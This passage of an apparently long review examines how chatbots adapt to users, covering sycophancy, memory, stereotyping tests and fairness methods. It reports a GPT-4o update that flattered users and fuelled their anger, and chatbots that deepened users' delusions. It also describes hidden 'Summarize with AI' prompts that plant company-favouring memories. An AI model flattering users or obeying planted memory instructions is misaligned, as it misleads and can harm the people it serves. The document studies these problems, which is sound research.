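Chatbots with much the same information about their listeners raised people's confidence or made their attitudes more extreme in some experiments, and did the opposite in others. Batista and Griffiths gave the chatbot the same kind of guess each time, and average confidence rose by 9.5 points when the chatbot was meant to confirm the guess and fell by 20.6 when it was meant to contradict it. Rathje and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and attitudes became more or less extreme depending on which instructions it had. The effect depended on how the system used the listener's view, which can help it find either material the listener will like or evidence the listener is missing.

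But a chatbot that always challenges its user will also weaken beliefs that are true. In the number puzzle, random examples helped people more than targeted contradiction did. In the conspiracy dialogues, the chatbot could safely argue against the user because the researchers had chosen beliefs that were very probably false. A general-purpose chatbot first has to work out whether the user is wrong, and on a question such as gun control there may be no agreed answer.

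Users give developers little encouragement to build chatbots that challenge them. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred chatbots that agreed with them. They also considered those chatbots unbiased, and the ones that challenged them highly biased.

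## Evidence from systems in public use

Laboratory tests show that a model can follow a user's stored opinions, but not how often it does so when people ask about homework, health or a quarrel at work. Measuring that requires records of real use, most of which belong to the companies that run the chatbots. The public evidence consists of what companies choose to report, chats that users donate to researchers, and accounts of cases that ended badly.

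### The same request under different names

Robinson, Gu-Lemberg and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. Their paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, is about fairness to the person using the chatbot. Earlier work on fairness mostly concerned people whom institutions judge using software, such as job applicants whose CVs a program screens.

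Users often give ChatGPT their names when they want help with an email. They can also include their names in custom instructions, which apply to every chat, and the memory feature can carry a name from one conversation to the next.

The researchers took real requests and had a language model answer each one under different names, such as John and Amanda. GPT-4o, which didn't receive the names, compared the two answers and rated whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. Using a model as the judge let them cover millions of requests without reading users' private chats. They tested six models on 66 kinds of task, with names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

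A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, even to the same person, so if it writes Amanda a story about a nurse and John one about an engineer, the difference may be due to chance. The researchers therefore looked for more stereotyping than chance would produce, which requires a very large sample when the effect is rare.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) checked its judge, GPT-4o, by giving a set of public chats to both GPT-4o and human raters. They agreed on gender more than 90% of the time. That is good, but it leaves some doubt about the exact rate of stereotyping, because a judge that differs from people on even a few pairs in a hundred could make more mistakes than there are real cases. The average is reliable only if mistakes in the two directions cancel out. On race and ethnicity, agreement was lower, and GPT-4o also found less stereotyping. ChatGPT may stereotype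 less by race than by gender, or GPT-4o may just be worse at detecting racial stereotyping.

Neither the quality nor the accuracy of the answers depended on the user's name. GPT-4o detected harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Long, open-ended answers were the most likely to contain a stereotype, and "Write a story" had the highest rate of any request. Some of the other differences were a matter of taste, such as users with female-sounding names getting more stories with female protagonists.

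A rate of 0.1% means about a thousand stereotyped answers per million. Few users would notice one, but OpenAI accepts that rare patterns can do harm in aggregate.

The researchers also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards the answers developers prefer, and found that it significantly reduced stereotyping. By contrast, stereotyping increased slightly in the captioning model that Qiu and colleagues trained to get high scores from a biased scorer.

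This study is still the best evidence of how often a chatbot stereotypes its users in ordinary traffic. But a name is a weak cue, and later tests found that models often fail to connect it with a group, so the study could miss a stronger reaction to a dialect or a stated identity. John and Amanda also differed only in name, so the test would give the same result even if ChatGPT copied every prejudice in its users' histories.

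### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI made the method part of its standard tests and now reports results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In the later version, the user says "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model greets them, and the user asks for something like a fairy tale.

For this version, OpenAI picked more than 600 requests on which GPT-4o-mini had been especially biased. It estimates that they are about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten. OpenAI (2025) reported 0.006 for o3, 0.007 for o4-mini and 0.004 for the older o1, which correspond to a net bias on about 6%, 7% and 4% of the hard requests before the division. OpenAI describes the three models as roughly equal, which is fair because the gap between o1 and o3 is about a dozen requests.

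Divided by ten, these rates are 0.4% to 0.7%, still several times higher than the 0.1% from 2024. The newer models are not necessarily more biased, because the requests differ and the factor of ten is only an estimate. The test could also understate the newer models' bias, because it uses the requests that GPT-4o-mini handled worst, and the newer models may do worst on different ones.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser, as slightly better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI had switched off the agent's memory at launch for security reasons, so the result doesn't measure the effect of stored data. In the 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI still used the test, with GPT-4o as the judge and only male and female names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores from different cards generally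 aren't comparable, because the company keeps changing its policies, graders and data. These results therefore can't reliably show whether bias is falling.

OpenAI has also tested its models for political bias. According to the summary in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, the models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The bias was usually personal opinion, one-sided coverage or charged language that escalated the user's own. OpenAI reports 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors.

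The escalation is closer to the 2023 warning than anything in the name tests, because the user introduces the slant and the model adds to it. However, it is a response to the wording of a single question, and a user with no history could trigger it.

### An update that learned from thumbs-up ratings

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed what can happen when a chatbot learns from its users' approval. The company finished rolling it out on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

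OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, which score answers for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made the shift worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

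OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the update's sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to an approving adviser.

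Every user received the same update, regardless of their history. But a model that has learned to agree with users will agree with each one about different things, so a single change in training can slant its answers differently for each person.

OpenAI had seen cases in which the model's memory of a user made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. This is weaker than what Jain and colleagues found with stored profiles in the laboratory. OpenAI didn't describe how it had looked for a broad effect. Such an effect would also have been hard to isolate in this episode, because the update both changed how the model used memory and added the ratings. The episode shows that a deployed chatbot became more sycophantic, but OpenAI published no measurements of users' beliefs, so it doesn't show whether anyone's views became more extreme as a result.

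### What ChatGPT writes down about people

European law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, relied on this right to study ChatGPT's memory. Eighty regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries. In conversations that produced at least one entry, roughly one message in eleven triggered an entry.

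| What the researchers found | Share of the 2,050 entries |
|---|---|
| Saved without a request from the user | 96% |
| Directly grounded in what the user had said | 84% |
| Contains psychological information | 52% |
| Contains personal data as European law defines it | 28% |
| Contains specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% |

The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". Users who worded their requests differently would be counted as not having asked, but it would take a great many such requests to change the overall finding.

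The psychological entries cover emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. One example records that a user fears failure, especially in big career decisions. In the laboratory, it was stored opinions of the user that skewed answers, so it matters that deployed systems store psychological information as well as facts like names and food allergies.

Few of the entries are specially protected, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry in their records. Health was the most common subject. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store such information unless the user asks it to.

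These categories are less reliable than the percentages suggest. GPT-4o sorted the entries, and on a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them 74% of the time on average for the two legal categories. This leaves a lot of room for error in a category that makes up only 7% of entries. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), described the 28% as sensitive data, but that category includes ordinary details such as a user's name.

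A larger project found the same pattern outside Europe and the United States. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Even after searching for requests in several languages and allowing for spelling mistakes, they found that more than 95% of memory entries were automatic.

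They also found that ChatGPT tends to record a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. A hypothetical user who mentions a few bad nights might end up with a note about insomnia. A note can exaggerate something the user really said, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the 84% in the table. But a stored record can be more skewed than the conversations behind it, even before the model uses it to answer anything. The memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested had a related fault. They often kept the user's mistake and dropped the assistant's correction.

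Both projects counted the short notes that ChatGPT saves during a conversation. These counts probably miss much of what the newer background process extracts from past chats, so the full record is likely larger.

Some of what a chatbot remembers may not come from the user. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed a chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If a chatbot later favours one of these companies, the slant is in stored data that the user didn't supply. Deleting a memory and asking again doesn't always show whether that memory caused the slant, because Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that chatbots could sometimes bring back memories she had deleted.

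Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewords users' requests before they are sent, to reveal less about the users. More than 94% of the reworded requests no longer tied sensitive information to the user, and they kept the meaning of the original. This could keep a belief or an illness out of the record, but it would also remove details that a good answer might need.

The researchers found that ChatGPT had stored a lot of information it could use to adapt to a user's bias, and that users mostly didn't choose what it stored. They didn't compare replies with and without these memories, so the study doesn't show how the memories affect the answers.

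### People drawn into false beliefs

The most alarming evidence comes from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

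The Human Line Project has collected almost 300 such cases. Reports have linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths, and families have filed five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies.

These numbers can't be converted into a rate, because an unknown number of cases never reached the project. The 300 that did are few compared with the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT alone had in the spring of 2025. There is also no comparison group. Some people develop delusions without a chatbot, and with so many users, some of them will be using one at the time. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to follow similar people who used a less agreeable chatbot or none.

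It is also unclear whether the bias that grew was Torres's own. He started with office tasks, and the published account mentions no earlier sign of his later belief that the world wasn't real. If he already faintly suspected this, the chatbot may have amplified the suspicion. If the idea first came up in the chat, there was no existing bias to amplify, and no one could have foreseen the belief from his history. Telling these cases apart would require his complete chats and memories, and some measure of what he believed beforehand.

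Torres and Brooks both began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, yet both continued to spiral. Two cases are very weak evidence, but the informed users in the simulations weren't fully safe from spiralling either.

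## When adaptation helps users the default serves badly

A model fitted to everyone at once fits the largest group best. Its default output is skewed for people outside that group, so a speaker that adapts to them can become more accurate or less biased. This is the hopeful part of the 2023 claim, but the experiment in *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* tested it only weakly, because the listeners with the least data weren't badly served to begin with. Better evidence comes from people whose language ordinary systems process poorly.

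### Speech recognisers that learn one voice

Cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) can make speech slurred, slow or strained. Speech recognisers often have little speech like this in their training data. The recogniser in *A Scalable Model Specialization Framework for Training and Inference using Submodels* (2022) was trained on thousands of hours of recordings, all from people with typical speech.

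Google's Project Euphonia set out to collect the missing recordings. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021) describes a collection of more than a million, from over 1,000 speakers. With these, researchers could take an ordinary recogniser and continue its training on one person's voice. They usually judge the result by its word error rate:

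word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) reports the project's finding that recognisers tuned to one speaker can substantially reduce this rate for both accented and disordered speech.

*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) took a public recogniser, trained several versions of it further and averaged them, which roughly halved the errors on a panel of 41 speakers. On a separate test, the new system got 7.81% of characters wrong, compared with 15.26% for the official baseline. The system was adapted to a group of speakers rather than to one person, and the official baseline was a different system, not the original recogniser before further training.

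Whether halving the errors matters depends on the starting error rate. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021), which covers 195 speakers, reports that Google Assistant carries out about 80% of home commands when the word error rate is 15%. The assistant can often still turn off the lights when the transcript of the request has a wrong word in it. A drop from 30% to 15% could therefore make the assistant usable for someone who couldn't use it before, while a drop from 4% to 2% would be hard to notice. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition* also warns that the error rate alone doesn't show whether a recogniser is useful to someone with a speech disorder.

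To get these gains, speakers first have to record themselves. The 128 people in the 2022 project had recorded an average of 2,154 phrases each, and none fewer than 250, which is a lot to ask of someone who finds speaking tiring. The on-device project also tried training on just 50 phrases per person. Project Euphonia has since released an app for recording phrases and the software to tune an open model with them, so people can adapt a model without Google's help.

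In these systems the person speaks and the model listens, the reverse of the situation in the 2023 warning, so this evidence is about understanding users rather than addressing them. There is also a right answer, which is the words the person said. A recogniser can't please anyone by writing down different words, so adapting it carries almost no risk of sycophancy.

### How a majority outvotes a minority

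When a chatbot writes the answers, there is often no transcript to check them against, and developers rely on people's ratings. The usual scoring model gives each answer a single score r, the same for every user, and predicts people's choices from the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when groups disagree, the best single fit to their ratings is the average of their preferences, weighted by how many ratings each group supplies. Suppose 80% of ratings come from people who choose answer A nine times out of ten, and 20% from people who choose it one time in ten. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so A gets the higher score. A chatbot trained to score well will give everyone A, including the people who reject it 90% of the time.

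Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that the mismatch has a minimum size, which grows as a group's share of the ratings shrinks and as its tastes become more distinctive. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the minimum applies even to a perfectly fitted scoring model.

They tested this with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4, varying the ratio of the two groups in the training data. The first three columns below come from their results. The last is the average a developer would see if the test users came in the same ratio as the raters.

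| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the scoring model predicts the minority's choices worse than chance, because it has learned the preferences of people who often want the opposite. Its average accuracy across users is still slightly higher than at 1:1, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the problem.

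Their remedy first has to find the groups, since ratings seldom come with labels. It starts with several scoring models, assigns each rater to the one that best explains that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. In their tests this sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. The chatbot then trains on the score of whichever group it currently serves worst:

maximise over chatbots: the lowest score that any group gives

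A chatbot trained the ordinary way on data split 10:1 in the majority's favor beat the original model in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. A chatbot trained with the new method won 57.5% and 60.0%. The majority apparently lost nothing, though the test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little.

This method produces one chatbot with a fairer default for everybody, rather than adapting to each listener. That works when one answer can satisfy both groups. In another of their experiments, 80% of raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But an answer can't be both long and short, so users who disagree about length need different answers, and the system has to find out which kind each user wants.

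### Learning one user's taste from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, have the scoring model infer this from the user's earlier choices:

1. The user compares a few pairs of answers, between two and eight in most of the language experiments.
2. An encoder turns those choices into a short list of numbers, z, which stands for the user's taste and how uncertain the system is about it.
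3. The scoring model rates new answers using r(A, z) in place of r(A), so the same answer can get different scores for different users.

One test of the new method used simulated users, some of whom preferred the more helpful of two answers and some the more honest. An ordinary scoring model built on Llama 2 7B predicted 47% of their choices, about as well as guessing, while the new method predicted 76%. With four types of user and the smaller GPT-2, the new method raised accuracy from 53% to 61%.

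These figures exaggerate what most users would notice, because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which everybody agreed. In a simpler test with made-up preferences about pets, the simulated users agreed on the best and worst pet but not on the two in between. GPT-2 with ordinary scoring was right on 95% of all pairs but only 63% of the disputed ones, while the new method got every pair right. The default can therefore fail on the questions where a minority's preferences matter, even though there may be only a few of them.

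In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) used real opinions from surveys of 22 American demographic groups and of people in 14 countries. A separate module learned from some of the groups how answers to one survey question relate to answers to others. Given a new group's answers to 15 to 20 questions, it predicted how that group would answer the rest. Its predictions matched the real distribution of answers better than those of the best rival method, by 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries.

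The comparison with simpler methods bears on stereotyping. When the researchers told Llama 2 only which group to answer for, in a question about climate change, it tended to put too much weight on one option, even where the group was divided. The module, which had learned to use the group's actual answers, kept more of the division. But pasting the example answers into the prompt, with no extra training, did worse than telling the model nothing about the group.

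People within a group hold different opinions, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the module on individuals, 100 from each of 15 surveys. It used 12 of each person's answers to predict the other 18, and again did better than the alternatives. All of these questions were multiple-choice, so the results show that a system can learn what people think from a small sample of their answers, but not that its written answers would serve them better.

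### Preferences nobody had a chance to express

All these methods learn from choices, and people can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the ratings do not record the first group's preference, however many of its members take part.

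To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants picked their favourite of four replies to everyday requests. Three replies represented different values, and the fourth was an ordinary one from Llama 3.3. The survey covered two well-known divisions in world opinion: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all the answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

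That figure may be too pessimistic, because the main analysis left out every choice in which the participant preferred the ordinary Llama reply, the cases where the default suited someone. The lack of variety is harder to dispute. When the researchers took four answers from the same model, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time on average.

Collecting answers from many models hardly helps. PRISM, a 2024 dataset unrelated to the PRISK test described earlier, contains 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 models, in conversations that were deliberately about values. Zhang and colleagues labelled the answers again according to each of the four values and trained models on the relabelled data. The models barely moved from their default behaviour, because the answers to choose from were too similar. The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses at once that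 "represent diverse values". The share of sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%, and models fine-tuned on these sets beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

They used this technique to build a new dataset, Community Alignment.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
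| Conversations per person (median) | 6 | 26 |

The last row is the most useful for personalisation, since six conversations provide little data to learn from and even less to test on. The models' narrow range of replies also limits what a chatbot can learn about a user in ordinary conversation. If it never offers the religious reply, the user's history won't show that they would have welcomed one.

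### Understanding a dialect and imitating it

Someone who writes in African American Language presumably wants the chatbot to understand them, but may not want it to reply in the same dialect. The scoring models described earlier were less accurate on questions in this dialect, and fixing that means improving comprehension, much like the work on disordered speech. Imitating the dialect changes how the chatbot addresses the user, which can go wrong even when it understands them perfectly.

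*Finding A Voice* (2025) examines chatbots that write or speak in the dialect. Such a chatbot could get every rule of grammar right and still come across as mockery, and the paper's rating form separates grammar from other possible failures. Raters judge whether the responses are grammatically correct and, in other items, whether the chatbot seems caring, trustworthy or offensive, whether it would understand them well, and whether they would rather talk to it than to the original version.

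The form also includes a question about whether the chatbot sounds like a middle-aged African American woman. A test needs a specific target, but a young man who writes in the same dialect would get replies in someone else's voice. The system would be stereotyping him by inferring a persona from his grammar, even if the imitation were flawless.

Caricature can also arise when a chatbot always picks the form most typical of a dialect instead of using each form about as often as the user does. For example, a user might leave out "is" in 30% of the sentences where the dialect allows it ("she nice"). The chatbot would leave it out every time, and its replies would sound like a parody even though each sentence was correct.

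In Takmaz and colleagues' experiment, successful descriptions tended to use words that people learn earlier in life. Such words may be the safer kind of adaptation for dialect speakers too, because a chatbot can use them to answer clearly without posing as a speaker of their dialect.

### What people should get for saying who they are

A system can serve a group better on average and still make things worse for some of its members. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a minimum standard for models that use group attributes such as age or sex. They call it fair use, and it has two conditions:

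- **Rationality:** a group's error with its own personalised predictions is no higher than with a generic model that ignores the attribute.
- **Envy-freeness:** a group's error with its own personalised predictions is no higher than with the predictions meant for any other group.

If a model breaks the rationality condition for a group, people in that group would do better to withhold the information. If it breaks envy-freeness, they would do better to lie about it. When both conditions hold, telling the truth gives each group the most accurate predictions it can get from the system.

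Suppose a chatbot answers one factual question from each of 1,000 users, of whom 800 are native English speakers and 200 are not. Its personalised version gives the native speakers more detail and simplifies answers for the others, sometimes so much that it omits a necessary condition and makes the answer wrong.

| Wrong answers | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| 800 native speakers | 160 (20%) | 120 (15%) |
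| 200 non-native speakers | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| Everyone | 200 (20%) | 180 (18%) |

Average accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, so a developer who looks at the bottom row will release the personalised version. But accuracy for non-native speakers falls from 80% to 70%, which breaks the rationality condition. If they would get only 44 wrong answers by claiming to be native speakers, the personalised version also breaks envy-freeness, although their best choice is to say nothing and get 40 wrong.

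The developer can easily fix this by personalising answers only for native speakers and giving everyone else the generic version. The total then falls to 120 + 40 = 160 errors, so protecting the smaller group also lowers the average error rate.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real medical data. They trained models with and without age and sex to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. Adding these attributes cut the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

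One common cause is that a simple model makes one adjustment for age and a separate one for sex. If young people and women both have a higher risk of some disease, the model must apply both increases to young women, even if their actual risk is low. Training a separate model for each group avoids this but leaves each model with less data. In one dataset, separate models raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by about 10%. In four of six medical datasets, the standard method made predictions significantly less accurate for at least one group, and no alternative avoided such harm in all six. The researchers concluded that the most reliable safeguard is to compare each group's results with those of a generic model, which is the only extra model needed.

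The conditions carry over to chatbots when answers can be judged right or wrong. Claude Opus failed the rationality condition in 2024, when it answered science questions much less accurately for a user whose biography described a less educated Iranian than for a user with no biography. The conditions are harder to apply to advice about where to live, because there is no error rate to compare. They are also easy to meet. If the generic model serves a group very badly and the personalised one serves it slightly less badly, both conditions can hold while the gap between groups stays as wide as before.

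Users can choose to disclose nothing only if they control what information the system has about them, and ChatGPT usually stores memories without the user asking it to.

### Why small groups are hard to check

In the invented example, non-native speakers lost ten percentage points. If there had been only 20 of them, that would be a net loss of two right answers. Perhaps three people went from right answers to wrong ones and one went the other way. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least three of the four changes would be losses about 31% of the time, so nobody could tell this result from luck. With 200 people and the same proportions, 30 would lose and 10 would gain, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

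Every added attribute divides people into smaller groups. Three yes-or-no attributes make 8 groups, and ten make 1,024. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, asked how far this can go before no statistical test can establish that every group benefits. They define the benefit of personalisation as the gain of the group that gains least:

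benefit = lowest value over all groups of (generic error − personalised error)

A test has to distinguish a model that harms at least one group from a model that gives every group a gain of at least ε. For d equally large groups with m people in each, they proved that in the worst case the test's error rate is at least

1 − (1/√d) × (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2).

The error rate is the average of the chance of approving a harmful model and the chance of rejecting a good one, so 50% is no better than tossing a coin. With 50,000 people and a gain of one percentage point, three attributes split the people into 8 groups of 6,250, and the formula does not rule out any error rate. A fourth attribute splits them into 16 groups of 3,125, and the lower bound on the error rate rises to about 53%. Even with data on all 8 billion people in the world, the limit is 18 attributes, because a 19th raises the bound from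 13% to 97%.

These are worst cases. Real data may be less difficult, and larger gains are much easier to confirm. But the PRISK profiles had ten entries each, many with more than two possible values, and a chatbot's memory can hold hundreds of entries, so a developer who says that personalisation helps every kind of user can't have checked every combination of values.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extended the theory to groups of unequal size and to outcomes measured on a scale. Scaled outcomes suit chatbots better because their answers are usually graded rather than marked right or wrong. On real datasets, they found effects that no test could confirm, given the number of people in each group. They also proved that personalisation can make a model's decisions easier to explain for some groups and harder for others without changing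 accuracy for any group, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss the difference.

Small groups are therefore the most likely to need something other than the default, but they are also the least able to show whether they got it.

### Conditions for helping

The danger of having too little data about a listener is that a chatbot may fill the gap with assumptions, as when a bad grade in science led a model to add emojis. A system that returns to its default when it is unsure avoids this. When Poddar and colleagues flipped half of a simulated user's answers at random, so that the answers carried no information, their method stopped personalising and did no worse than the ordinary scoring model. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest not asking for sensitive information unless it demonstrably improves the predictions.

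Adaptation is also more likely to help if the listener chose it. People who record phrases for a speech recogniser know what they are giving and why, and they can go back to the ordinary version if the new one is no better. A user whose dialect or memories trigger a change they never asked for may not know there is another version to compare it with. Choice isn't enough, though, because participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the chatbots that agreed with them.

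The goal of the adaptation is therefore the most important condition. The recogniser learns to get a person's words right, while methods that learn preferences learn whatever the person prefers. Their mathematics does not distinguish a neglected taste from a prejudice, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their method could reproduce or amplify harmful views. One of Poddar's simulated users wants the more helpful answer whether or not it is honest, so a system that has learned this user's taste well will sometimes score the less honest answer higher. For a chatbot to help underrepresented users as the recognisers do, its developers need some measure of success besides the user's approval, such as whether the user understood the answer or whether it was correct.

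## How fairness in personalised text is measured

Personalised answers are meant to differ between users, but a man and a woman who ask about pensions should still get equally good advice. To measure fairness rather than the user's approval, developers have to decide which differences are unfair, and people disagree about that.

Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, varied the names, roles, locations, dialect and style in requests to text generators and examined how people expected the systems to respond. Some wanted the output to change because of social norms, cultural differences or a wish to accommodate the user. Others wanted it to stay the same because they thought adaptation was unnecessary, too hard for a machine to do well, or likely to rest on false assumptions.

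Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assume a fair model would ignore group differences. That assumption works for a science question, but such a test could penalise a model for using plainer English with someone who needs it.

### Recommendation texts for men and women

In *COFFEE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for a narrower definition of unfairness. They studied programs that learn from customers' reviews and write a new text for each pair of customer and product, explaining why a shop is recommending the product. They measured the quality of a text by how many different features of the product it mentioned.

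In Amazon's film reviews, men generally mentioned more features than women. A program trained on these reviews also mentioned more features in the texts it wrote for men. The researchers argue that a program may imitate a customer's style, but that people who write short reviews should still get informative texts.

This can be unfair even if the texts contain no stereotypes about women, because the quality of service is uneven. Unusually, the unevenness comes from the listeners' own data.

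The paper's restaurant data suggest that the program inherited the skew rather than amplifying it. Real reviews mentioned an average of 3.15 features for the cheapest restaurants and 4.38 for the most expensive, a gap of 1.23. The program's texts mentioned 3.26 and 4.03, a gap of 0.77. However, this skew concerns the restaurant, not the reader.

### The same customer with one attribute changed

The researchers' condition for fairness is that the expected quality of a text must not change when only the customer's gender changes:

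E[Q(text) | u, i, gender set to a] = E[Q(text) | u, i, gender set to a′]

Here u is the customer, i is the product, Q is the quality of a text, and E is the average over the texts the program might write. The full definition is stricter because it requires the whole distribution of quality to match, not just the average. For example, if men always got six features, while women got twelve half the time and none otherwise, the averages would match but the distributions would differ.

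Testing this condition requires a gender setting that can be switched. The original program stored each customer as one list of numbers that mixed gender with tastes. Wang and colleagues split the list into a part for gender, which all customers of that gender share, and a part for tastes. On the games and restaurant data, they also trained a second program to guess the protected attribute from the remaining numbers, and trained the text generator to make those guesses fail.

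They then added a penalty to the training:

loss = ordinary training error + λ × |average quality with a − average quality with a′|

The number λ sets how much fairness matters during training. The model writes several texts under each gender setting, counts their features, and becomes less likely to write texts that widen the gap between the settings. It could also close the gap by making the better texts worse, so another weight lets developers put more emphasis on improving the poorer ones.

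They report two main kinds of gap:

individual gap = average over customers and products of |quality with a − quality with a′|

group disparity = |average quality for men − average quality for women|

The individual gap can differ from the gap between group averages. If switching the gender setting added two features for half the customers and removed two for the rest, the individual gap would be two even if men and women had the same average.

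### Results on Amazon Games

The table shows results for video game reviews. The last column uses BERTScore, which compares the meaning of each text with that of the customer's own review.

| Version | Group disparity | Individual gap | Features per text | Similarity to own review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1.18 | not measured | 6.53 | 14.14 |
| Gender as a separate input, no penalty | 1.40 | 2.68 | 5.78 | 14.08 |
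| Gender information removed | 0.62 | not measured | 6.12 | 12.84 |
| Penalty on features | 0.68 | 1.26 | 6.34 | 14.12 |
| Penalty on features and length | 0.08 | 1.15 | 6.27 | 14.02 |

The original program had a disparity of 1.18 features without explicit gender input, and adding that input raised it to 1.40. Removing gender information nearly halved the original disparity but made the texts less like the customers' own reviews. The best version reduced the disparity to 0.08, or about one feature in every twelve texts.

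This version's BERTScore was almost unchanged, but other measures of text quality fell. A score for words shared with the customer's review dropped from 19.95 to 17.38, and one for shared pairs of words from 5.37 to 3.70. Because the customer's own review counts as the ideal text in these scores, a fuller text for someone who writes brief reviews will usually score lower. Part of the drop may therefore reflect the fairness the researchers were aiming for.

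The individual gap of 1.15 is harder to interpret because the researchers averaged only three texts per setting, and taking the absolute value turns random differences in either direction into a positive gap. If feature counts for the same customer and product had a standard deviation of about 1.8, chance alone would produce a gap this large.

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes a way to handle this problem in long answers. The method compares answers claim by claim, then tests whether they vary more between groups than within the same group.

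### What people thought of the texts

Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate texts about films on a five-point scale. Each questionnaire showed one text for a real customer and one for the same customer with the gender switched. The researchers collected 150 valid questionnaires for the original program and 150 for the version with the penalty.

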